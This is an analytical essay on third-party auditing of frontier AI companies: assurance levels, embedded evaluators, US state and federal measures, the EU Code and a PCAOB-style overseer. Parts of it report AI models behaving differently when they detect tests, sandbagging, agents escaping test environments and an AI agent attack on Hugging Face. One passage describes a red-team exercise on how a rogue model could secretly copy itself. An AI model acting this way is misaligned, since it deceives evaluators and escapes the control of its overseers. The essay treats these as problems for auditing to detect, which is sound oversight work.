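The paper by Brundage and colleagues is the most detailed proposal for going beyond such evaluations. Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which he describes in *The Launch of AVERI* as a non-profit think tank that aims to make third-party auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". Other contributors include staff of METR, Transluce and AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1, so some of them would gain work from the audits they recommend.

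The proposal defines a frontier AI audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". A model counts as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. The proposal is for models whose weights the developer keeps secret, and only parts of it suit models that anyone can download.

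The audit covers four categories of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, fraud or help with biological weapons
- unintended behaviour, such as an agent permanently deleting important files
- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model's weights or customers' data
- "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm

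Brundage and colleagues checked the list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The list covered all of them except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as incidents with Waymo's self-driving cars, and those that did no serious harm. This is a sensible test, though it cannot reveal risks that have never materialised. Brundage and colleagues also deliberately left out gradual changes to society, such as the loss of skills among people who leave their thinking to AI, because an auditor cannot easily trace these to one company's actions.

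### Four ways to be right about a model and wrong about the company

Suppose a developer's public chatbot refuses to write code for cyberattacks, and an auditor confirms this. Brundage and colleagues describe four "abstraction errors" that could make the finding misleading.

The first is portfolio blindness. Developers run many models at once, including research versions and versions for particular customers. The company in the example may sell security firms a version that does write attack code, with few checks on who uses it.

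Configuration drift is a change in the software around the model. A week after the audit, engineers might loosen a filter because it blocks too many harmless questions, or give the chatbot a tool that runs code. The audit's finding would then no longer hold, even though the model is the same.

A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe, which Brundage and colleagues call non-compositional safety. For example, a chatbot may refuse to plan an attack but agree to scan a network, explain a flaw and write a harmless-looking script, and an agent can chain these steps together into an attack. The reverse also happens, when strong outside controls make a dangerous model fairly safe to use.

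The last error is boundary mismatch. A chatbot may have excellent protection against abuse while the servers that store its weights do not. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any filters. Thieves have already stolen AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

To avoid these errors, the auditor would examine the company's models and systems, computing hardware, and governance together. Hardware matters partly because chips the company cannot account for may be running a model the auditor does not know about. Governance includes who can stop a release and whether staff feel pressure to cut corners.

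The case for auditing the whole company is strong, but the resulting verdict is hard to make precise. "The company manages its risks well" is no easier to audit than "the hiring tool is fair". Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard method yet for combining findings about models, chips and management into one judgement, and call for research on it.

Under the proposal, private firms would do most of the auditing, both because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and to prevent one institution from holding all the power over AI oversight. Governments would set minimum requirements, and a public-interest body would oversee the auditors.

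### The four AI Assurance Levels

The proposal's AI Assurance Levels (AALs) tell readers how much an auditor has done to rule out mistakes and, at the higher levels, deception.

| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; the model's written reasoning; a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests, brief red-teaming, interviews with key staff | Already possible |
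| AAL-2, moderate | Months, at least | Grey-box access to key systems; safety documents, samples of training logs, records of computing use and past incidents | Repeating some company tests, longer red-teaming, wider interviews, checking that the tested model is the deployed one | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring, and review of major decisions as the company makes them | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
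| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; inspections at short notice | Several independent teams, checks on the chips themselves, rewards for whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2, and that the upper two levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. AAL-4 may eventually serve to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

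The requirements for auditors also rise with each level. A small team that discloses its conflicts of interest can carry out an AAL-1 audit. AAL-2 requires accredited organisations, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and limits on how much an auditor can depend on one client. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company has to fund the audit, and an oversight body can inspect it. AAL-4 would probably need government involvement.

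At every level, a conclusion would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and filter settings, and would lapse when they change. Auditors might review governance once or twice a year, examine each major release or incident as it occurs, and use software to monitor changes in everyday behaviour. This would go further than AIUC-1's quarterly tests, but nobody has agreed how large a change must be to require another review.

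The levels are flawed because they combine the certainty of an audit's conclusions with the share of the company it examines, and both increase from AAL-1 to AAL-4. In accounting, limited and reasonable assurance describe different degrees of certainty about the same statement. An auditor with two years of white-box access to a single model would know a great deal about that model, but the audit would not fit any of the levels. Reporting scope and certainty separately would be clearer.

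Calling the lowest level an audit may also overstate what it provides. Brundage and colleagues concede that it would not qualify as one under the standards of some other professions. At this level, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value and cannot detect intentional concealment.

### One claim at each level

Suppose the company claims that "our safeguards block help with cyberattacks". All the figures that follow are invented.

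**At AAL-1**, the auditor has three weeks and writes 1,000 requests for help with an attack. The model gives useful help with 700 of them when its filters are off and six when they are on. The auditor can conclude that the safeguards in the version the company supplied worked on nearly all these requests. But attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 0.6% chance of success, an attacker who made 500 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.994⁵⁰⁰). The auditor also cannot tell whether customers use the same version, or whether a more skilled tester would have found an easy way past the filters.

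At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and finds that the company published the best of three results. The auditor also confirms that the model's statistical signature matches that of the public product, then learns from release records that security firms receive a version with weaker filters. The auditor can conclude that the claim is broadly true of the chatbot and false of the security firms' version. Systems outside the sample could still be worse, and the auditor has to assume that the company is not actively hiding anything.

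**At AAL-3**, the auditor can see every known model and deployment, including agents that only employees use. If an engineer loosens a filter, for example, monitoring software reports it, and the audit's conclusion is suspended until the auditor checks the change. The auditor can say whether the claim holds across the company today and whether records of computing use show no secret training run above an agreed size. Someone who expects the company to cheat at every opportunity would still worry that the company had tampered with the monitoring software.

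**At AAL-4**, the auditor assumes that the company may be running an unfiltered copy on hidden chips. Hardware checks, surprise inspections and a second team of auditors are meant to find it. If they work and find nothing, the auditor can conclude that no significant unfiltered system is running, even a hidden one. An unknown method of evasion could still defeat them. AAL-4 was infeasible when Brundage and colleagues wrote their paper, because much of the necessary technology did not exist.

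At every assurance level, the auditor has to know what "block" means, because one company might accept six failures in 1,000 requests while another accepts none. Brundage and colleagues say that no universally accepted or sufficiently granular criteria exist for auditing frontier AI. They describe the AALs as "preliminary sketches" for an oversight body to specify more rigorously. Existing regulations also contain few substantive requirements and mostly oblige companies to have a safety policy.

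An auditor could therefore be almost certain that a company keeps a promise that means very little. An auditable version of the claim would specify the systems and kinds of attack it covers, the number of attempts, the testers' skill and the highest acceptable rate of successful attacks. Someone other than the company should set that rate, or the result will resemble Facebook's benchmarks under the Digital Services Act.

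### METR's reviews as test cases

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. In that report, Anthropic assessed the risk that its own models would work against the company or its users. METR's review resembles what accountants call attestation, in which an outsider checks a company's statement. The reviewer can challenge the company's reasoning as well as its scores, which is an advantage over an ordinary model test. But the company still decides which risks to discuss and supplies much of the evidence.

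The AAL-1 label deserves some caution. Three of the paper's contributors work for METR, and the paper also states that frontier AI auditing as it defines the term "does not yet exist". That is consistent with the label only if AAL-1 is a step towards an audit rather than a full audit. Nobody outside the group has yet drawn up a test for awarding the level.

As part of a METR project in 2026, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of an evil version of its model Claude (Wiblin, 2026). The tester had to work out how such a model could run copies of itself in the company without permission. An outsider with black-box access could not do this, because the answer depends on the company's monitoring, permissions and staff. The project also assessed OpenAI, and METR planned a second round within months.

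This suggests that the forecast for AAL-2, early to mid-2026, was partly right. Deeper access arrived roughly on time, as an outside organisation could examine a frontier company's internal controls by May. That exercise lasted three weeks, well short of the months that AAL-2 requires, although it was only one part of METR's project. AAL-2 also calls for accredited auditors, and its forecast assumed investment in standard methods and in the protection of trade secrets. The standards and accreditation needed for an AAL-2 audit were still missing in September, when the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) was proposing a body to accredit and fund evaluators, and companies tested their own systems or picked the outside assessors.

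### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators permanently inside frontier AI companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic would start with itself. The company already published hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei wrote in an essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, treats this as a rare admission that a long report may be incomplete.

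The technical argument for the plan is persuasive. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, explains in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. A misaligned model might do serious damage inside the company long before then, for example by tampering with its successor. Apollo argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the problem behind the recent attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the plan because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but that doesn't weaken its argument about timing.

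Amodei compared his plan with banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Experts cited in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, consider the comparison weak. Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in banking law at the University of Wyoming, notes that US bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity, limit its growth, replace its managers or, in extreme cases, close it. Amodei's evaluators could investigate and publish, but could not stop a company from training or releasing a model. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security firm XBOW tests unreleased models, confirmed that evaluators have no veto, though they can make sure a company knows about a risk before it decides.

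Hill's more damaging criticism is that evaluators look much like an internal compliance department if the company chooses them, limits what they see and can ignore their conclusions. Internal audits such as Google's SMACTR are useful, but Brundage and colleagues consider them not independent enough on their own, even if the auditors have some freedom from the product teams. An audit by outsiders should still count as external if they work in the company's offices.

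Embedded evaluators' lack of a veto matters less. Financial auditors cannot close a company either, but their opinions influence it because investors and regulators act on them. An embedded evaluator who can publish a damning report may have similar influence, but only if the company cannot switch to a gentler evaluator the next year, as X switched auditors under the Digital Services Act.

Evaluators may also become lenient without any threat. They share an office with the people they assess, may admire them and may want to work with them later. Hill notes that critics often accuse bank supervisors of getting too close to the banks, even though supervisors have legal powers and public salaries. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* warns that embedding evaluators could make evaluation on the company's terms seem normal. AAL-3 has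 the same weakness, because the lead auditor stays for several years.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Buolamwini of the Gender Shades study.

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Frontier companies may not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or reward particular findings.
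2. Each company takes in several evaluation organisations, which may say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the board.
4. The company may not retaliate over unflattering findings, and funding continues in spite of them.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

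The first condition would close one of the gaps in AEF-1 because it bars control by any frontier company, not just the one being evaluated. The letter does not mention job offers, and it lets the companies choose the evaluators. It would be better if an outside body chose them and rotated the individuals while keeping the same organisation, so that the company would deal with experienced evaluators but could not wait for a sympathetic one.

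Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators publicly verify or falsify them. This would give embedded work a definite end product, which general access to an office does not. It would also expose a company that avoids making claims, but only if someone else has decided which claims it needs to make.

### Payment and a small pool of experts

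An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to please that company, even if the fee does not depend on the result. In other industries, auditors often have to monitor their dependence on any client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of their annual fees. An audit firm with only frontier AI clients, all paying the same, would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and there may not be that many frontier companies. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that auditors could also work for other kinds of company or that AI might need a higher limit.

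They asked for progress towards other ways of paying for audits by the end of 2026. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the first money. This would weaken the link between one company's payment and one auditor's findings. Since the forum represents the companies, it should not decide which evaluators get the money. A fund also would not help an evaluator if a company refused to give it access. Evaluators need to receive funding and access together, which is an argument for the clearinghouse or something like it.

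The shortage of experts complicates rules about auditors' independence. The people who best understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them, and many own shares that are hard to sell because the companies are private. A strict ban on such ties would exclude much of the available talent, while a loose one would lead to more cases like those Bak-Coleman found.

Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but let other team members own them if they disclose it. Recent employees could work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions. This is a reasonable compromise, although a lead auditor could just approve whatever subcontractors with conflicts of interest had done. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings would make that riskier for them. Universities could supply more people without such ties,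 but these people would need training, and academics may also hope for a job at a frontier company.

### What the public may read

Evaluators will learn things that nobody should publish, such as a working method for bypassing a safeguard. Under Amodei's plan, evaluators could publish their findings after limited redaction. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow redaction only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customer information, privacy, security or public safety.

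Those grounds are legitimate but broad. In the cyberattack example, publishing the successful requests would be dangerous and would also embarrass the company. The company could ask to remove them as a security risk and leave only the statement that the auditor "identified areas for improvement". Readers would need to know how many failures there were and how severe they were, and that information would not help an attacker much.

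Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the board and senior executives, and in some cases to a regulator. The public would get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair, and an arbitrator would settle disputes over redaction. The auditor's confirmation is the most useful part, because it makes the auditor answerable for what the company leaves out. They also want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason. This rule is sound when the company could have shared the information safely.

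Technology may eventually reduce the conflict. OpenMined, a developer of privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to try a system that runs the evaluation in a protected area of a chip. The AI company does not see the test questions, and the evaluator does not see the model's confidential details. So far they have tried it only on small models that are not in commercial use.

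### Models that recognise a test

Even when a company is honest, its evidence may be wrong, because a model can behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Apollo gives this "evaluation awareness" as one of three reasons why testing the final version of a model is not enough. Brundage and colleagues warn of a related problem, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly to seem less dangerous.

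Suppose a model helps with 2% of attack requests in ordinary use, but with only 0.1% of those it identifies as likely tests. If it identifies 90% of the auditor's requests as likely tests, the auditor will measure an average rate of 0.29% (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2%), about a seventh of the true rate. A larger test would make the auditor more confident in this estimate without making it more accurate. After 10,000 requests, the auditor would expect 29 failures, and a standard margin of error would put the rate between about 0.2% and 0.4%.

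An auditor with access to the model's written reasoning can set aside the runs in which that reasoning shows suspicion of a test. Of the 1,000 remaining requests, about 20 would succeed, which is the true rate of 2%. But suspicion may not appear in the written reasoning, and the tests that arouse no suspicion may be unusual in other ways. At AAL-2, the auditor could also look for signs of suspicion inside the model. These methods are still immature, so auditors should report how often the model seemed to recognise a test and give the results with and without those runs.

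Records of ordinary use are better evidence than tests, because nobody has staged them. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) applies here, because an evaluator with employee-level access may learn little from tests that the model can recognize as tests. But most records of ordinary use contain customers' data, which even the AI Evaluator Forum's letter lets companies withhold. Embedded evaluators could start with logs from the companies' own employees, who use the same models, often with wider permissions and before release. Those logs contain less confidential information from outsiders.

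## Laws and pledges that call for audits before a standard exists, 2025 to 2026

Evaluators have so far examined frontier companies from the inside only by invitation. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of these companies, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Cooley's client note *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with earlier laws in California, New York and the EU, under which developers mostly assess their own risks and publish the results.

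Four measures now call for an outsider to examine frontier AI, but only one is a law that requires an audit. None comes with an agreed standard for conducting the examination.

| | EU Code of Practice | Illinois SB 315 | Draft federal act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary way of complying with the AI Act | Law | Discussion draft | Voluntary pledge |
| Companies covered | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | The same revenue threshold | Six signatories |
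| What the outsider examines | The model's dangerous abilities and tendencies | Whether the company follows its own safety framework | Whether it follows the framework, and whether the framework is good enough | Whether the company's controls work as intended |
| Who gets the report | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary | State agencies; the public gets a summary and a redacted report | A federal center, and state attorneys general who ask for it | A committee of the company's board |
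| Start | August 2025 | January 2028 | Within a year of enactment | Signed September 2026 |

### Outside evaluators under the EU Code

The EU AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. It does not require them to hire outsiders. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test their models as well.

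The company can do without outsiders in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. The second is when the company looked early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Companies may need this second exception often, because so few people can do this work.

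Evaluators qualify if they know the relevant risk, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect trade secrets. The company must give them enough time and access, which can include the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company may not store or analyse their test questions without permission. This rule is useful because a company that had the questions could train its next model to pass.

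The evaluators' reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company publishes a summary of its own report only as far as that helps others assess or reduce the risk. The company also sets the level of risk it will accept, so it decides whether the evaluators' results are acceptable. Meta refused to sign the Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on evaluators.

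### Illinois and the company's own promises

Under SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, a large developer must write, publish and update a "frontier AI framework". LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists the topics it must cover, including how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks, protects its systems, uses outside evaluators and handles models that only its own staff use. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) notes that the audit requirement starts a year later.

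The auditor checks whether the company complies with its framework. According to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft, the auditor must be qualified and have no financial interest in the developer. The company publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and sends them to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The act also covers the auditor's access and how long the company must keep the results.

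An auditor can check whether a company complied with its framework, but the result depends on what the company promised. Suppose Company A's framework blocks the release of any model that solves more than 40% of a set of test tasks on biological weapons, and the company releases a model that solves 35%. Company B sets its limit at 10% and releases a model that solves 12%. The auditor has to report a breach at Company B, although its model is less dangerous, and the company's lawyers will probably suggest a higher limit for next year.

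Publishing the frameworks offers some protection against this, since anyone can compare the two without an auditor and ask why Company A tolerates four times as much. An audit is still useful because it can confirm that a company does what it has published, which nobody outside these companies can currently do.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The attorney general will at least receive the audits directly, whereas New York City's enforcers and researchers had to search for them.

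### California and Virginia start with the auditors

California and Virginia enacted measures concerning AI auditors in 2026, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published that October by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition. The group testified at hearings on the California bills and helped word the Illinois one, so it is well informed but not neutral.

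California's SB 813 directs the Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, the private bodies that would audit AI developers. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Both measures cover auditors, while the requirement for audits comes from other laws, such as the one in Illinois.

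A register lets the state know who works as an auditor and remove those who misbehave, but clients may mistake registration for accreditation. Until the working groups finish, an auditor could advertise a California registration without following any agreed method.

The ban also needs a narrow definition of "audit". If it covered every outside test of an AI system, it would have applied to ProPublica's journalists when they examined COMPAS. A ban limited to audits that a law requires, or that a company uses as proof of compliance, would apply to firms that sell easy certificates but not to researchers.

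Virginia's HB 797 only calls for a study, in which the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science will recommend how to license auditors, under either an existing agency or a new one. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. If they pass it quickly, Virginia could have licensed auditors in time for the first Illinois audits, but Illinois would not have to prefer them. An auditing firm could be registered in one state and licensed in another, while its only client legally required to have an audit is in a third.

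### A federal licence for auditors

The most complete set of audit rules is in a bill that Congress has not passed, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan sponsored the discussion draft, dated 2 June. It would cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They would have to hire a licensed verification organisation within a year of the act's passage and every six months after that.

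The licences would come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Department of Commerce that tests AI models. Each applicant would submit a plan with the tests, measures and methods it intends to use, and explain how it will keep them up to date. The center's director would grant a licence only after finding every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. The director would also set minimum requirements for all audits. In effect, competing auditors would write the first versions of the standard.

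Under this draft, the director must revoke an auditor's licence if the auditor departs seriously from its plan, loses its independence or fails to keep up with the technology, or if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophe. An auditor would therefore risk its whole business by being lenient, whereas auditors of online platforms in the EU risk losing a client when they are strict.

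On request, the developer must give the auditor unredacted records and access to its systems and staff, as far as reasonably needed for the audit. It may set only narrow conditions to protect trade secrets, and the auditor must describe any significant limit on access in the report. The lead auditor personally signs the report and certifies that it leaves out nothing important and that the organisation has no conflict of interest.

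Under the draft, if new information or a change to a model undermines an audit's conclusion, the auditor has seven days to tell the director. The developer then has seven days to reply, and must attach the auditor's signed opinion on whether the reply is adequate. None of the state laws has a process this fast for dealing with outdated audits.

### How much risk is acceptable?

Under the U.S. House of Representatives draft, the auditor, unlike the one in Illinois, would judge whether the company's framework is good enough as well as whether the company follows it. The draft treats protection as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophe means the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as AI help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or a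 model that escapes control.

Suppose an auditor expects a model to bring $5 billion in benefits and considers one possible accident, which would cost $1 trillion. No existing test can show whether the chance of that accident is 0.4% or 0.6%. If the auditor puts it at 0.4%, the expected loss is $4 billion and the model passes, but a colleague who puts it at 0.6% gets $6 billion and fails the model.

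The benefits are just as uncertain, and the developer has a strong incentive to be optimistic about them. If it persuades the auditor that the model will bring in $50 billion, even a 4% chance of the trillion-dollar accident becomes acceptable. This criterion is about as unreliable for auditors as the word "fair" was for the hiring tool.

An adequacy test is still better than none. An auditor who must defend a figure for the risk has to show some reasoning, and a regulator can compare one auditor's reasoning with another's. The director could make the test workable by setting limits for particular dangers, such as the highest acceptable success rate for attacks on a model's safeguards against weapons requests. The draft lets the director write such rules and gives the Commerce Department a parallel power to set thresholds for the frameworks.

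### What the draft leaves unsettled

The developer chooses the verification organisation and presumably pays it. An organisation that gets its income from auditing frontier companies cannot be fully independent of the AI industry, regardless of its plan. The draft requires organisations to disclose their funding sources and leaves any limits on that funding to the director's regulations.

The public would learn little from the audits, because the reports go to the director and the draft exempts them from the Freedom of Information Act, the law under which Americans can request government records. Illinois is more open with the public, though its audit is less thorough.

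Penalties can reach $1 million per violation per day, far more than in Illinois. A year-long violation could cost $365 million, or 73% of the revenue of a company at the threshold. But the center that issues the licences would close three years after the act's passage unless Congress renewed it. A developer that waited for the deadline would undergo four audits before then, which would give a new profession little chance to find out which methods work.

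The wording also leaves the frequency of audits unclear. One clause requires them every six months, while another lets the director demand them "more frequently than once every 12 months". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that in late September 2026 Congress was still deadlocked over AI legislation and President Trump still opposed it.

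### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a short document called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that three of the six companies had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside a test environment.

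The accord commits each company to four layers of "controls and audits", detailed in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

1. Internal controls monitor the abilities and alignment of models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also have to ensure that models do not hack into systems.
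2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the people who run the controls and receives reports from them and from the internal and external auditors. It also makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

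Banks and other large companies organise their controls in much the same way. A separate board committee matters because, if an auditor reports only to the managers in charge of the product, those managers may not pass the report on.

The outside assessment is the vaguest part of the accord, which accepts either an auditor or an evaluator even though they do different jobs. A company could keep the pledge by hiring a team to attack its models for a week or by hiring accountants to read its procedures for six months.

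"As intended" is also a weak criterion, because the company decides what it intends. A company might intend its monitoring to detect within 24 hours that an agent has left its test environment. If an agent escapes and the alarm sounds after 23 hours, the auditor can truthfully report that the control worked as intended, even though the agent had most of a day to do damage.

Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain clients from rules on qualifications, but she is right about the gap. She wants assessors to disclose their commercial ties before the work begins, use defined criteria and undergo independent quality reviews. She also points out that experts in model behaviour and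 experts in company controls each lack some of the other's skills, which is a reason to hire both.

Nobody announced a way to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

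A pledge like this can still have consequences. The leaders of six companies have publicly agreed that outside assessment is "critical", which will make it awkward for them to tell a legislature that it is unworkable. They also agreed to meet regularly to draw up safety standards and best practices, which may become the audit standard by default if nobody else writes one soon.

### Who should write the standard?

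In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei each published a plan for regulation. Constantin (2026) found in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that all three supported independent testing and a body led by the United States, but disagreed about the government's role in it.

In 2024, Manheim and colleagues argued for a permanent audit standards board for AI. They say that people who want AI to follow the example of aviation, nuclear power, medicine or accounting tend to copy those industries' documents and overlook the bodies that maintain them. The board would revise audit methods as AI systems change and give people affected by AI a part in deciding what auditors look for. It would also have auditors examine the whole development process, because some faults are much easier to find there than in a finished model.

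This is persuasive about maintenance but less so about authority, because a board with no legal power would publish one more document for companies to ignore, which is the problem Manheim and colleagues started from.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a slower and more open route. It drafts texts in public workshops and revises them after written comments. The Transparency Coalition considers NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework the only generally recognised one of its kind, and NIST is now updating it. In 2025 NIST also began writing "zero drafts", early versions of standards that it develops with public comments and then passes to private standards bodies to save them time at the start. NIST's texts have authority because so many people have had a chance to object to them. However, they are voluntary, and the framework covers how an organisation should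 manage risk, so it gives auditors criteria but little guidance on how to audit.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests leading models, often before release, and publishes much of the software and some of the tests it uses. Since 2024 anyone has been able to download Inspect, its program for running evaluations. A method that the institute's staff use every week is likely to be practical, and they can change it without waiting for a committee. However, the institute is not a regulator and depends on companies for access. Its tools can standardise how models are measured, but they don't determine who may audit a company or what happens to an auditor who does it badly.

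These routes could supply different parts of a standard. The institutes that do the testing can supply methods, and NIST is well placed to turn them into texts that many companies accept. Rules on independence, evidence and discipline need a body that can punish people. Brundage and colleagues propose one modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed on American stock exchanges.

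### How the PCAOB works

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, appoints the PCAOB's five members. Exactly two must be current or former certified accountants, so accountants always hold a minority of the seats.

To set a rule, the board publishes a proposal, collects comments and votes on a final text, which takes effect only if the SEC approves it. The rules cover how auditors plan their work, what evidence they need, how they document it and what they write in the report.

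Every year, inspectors visit the firms that audit more than 100 listed companies. They visit smaller firms at least once every three years. They select some of each firm's audits, favoring risky ones, and check whether the evidence in the files supports the auditor's opinion. In 2023, they found that the evidence was insufficient in 46% of the audits they reviewed. That figure overstates the problem across all audits because inspectors favor risky ones, but without inspections nobody would have known about those cases.

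The board publishes the faults it finds in individual audits without naming the clients. It keeps its criticism of a firm's general quality control confidential for a year and publishes it only if the firm has not fixed the problems by then. For serious misconduct, the board can fine a firm or an individual, ban a person from the work, or cancel a firm's registration, after which the firm may not audit listed companies. The firm can appeal to the SEC.

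Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, most of it in proportion to the companies' market value. The audited companies still hire and pay their own auditors, so the basic conflict of interest remains. The PCAOB tries to make it risky for auditors to give in to it.

Nobody has a duty to check the evidence behind an AI auditor's conclusions, whether an auditor of an online platform declares that a company assessed its risks properly or a laboratory reports that its software performed "as expected". An overseer could start checking this evidence before anyone had agreed on a full set of tests, because an inspector can recognise missing evidence under almost any method.

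### Where the comparison breaks down

In April 2003 the PCAOB adopted the accounting profession's existing standards, which had developed over decades, as its interim rules and then revised them piece by piece. An AI overseer could also borrow existing material, such as the IAASB's general assurance standards and the evaluators' AEF-1 conditions, but it would have no accepted way to investigate whether a model is hiding an ability.

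An overseer of AI auditors would also lack criteria. The PCAOB regulates auditors, while a separate organisation, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules that companies' accounts have to follow. An auditor who finds that a company has counted revenue too early can point to the rule the company broke. An overseer of AI auditors could punish an auditor for failing to test a safeguard, but neither could look up how often the safeguard is allowed to fail. Someone has to write that rule, and it should not be the auditors, because writing it means deciding how much danger the public should accept.

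Thousands of listed companies need a financial audit every year, while perhaps a dozen or fewer AI developers would need an audit under the laws described here. If six developers had two audits a year, inspectors could review all twelve. But regulators would find it hard to carry out a threat to cancel an audit firm's registration if only three firms could do the work. Accounting already has a version of this problem. After Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed, only four giant accounting firms remained, and regulators have good reason not to lose another.

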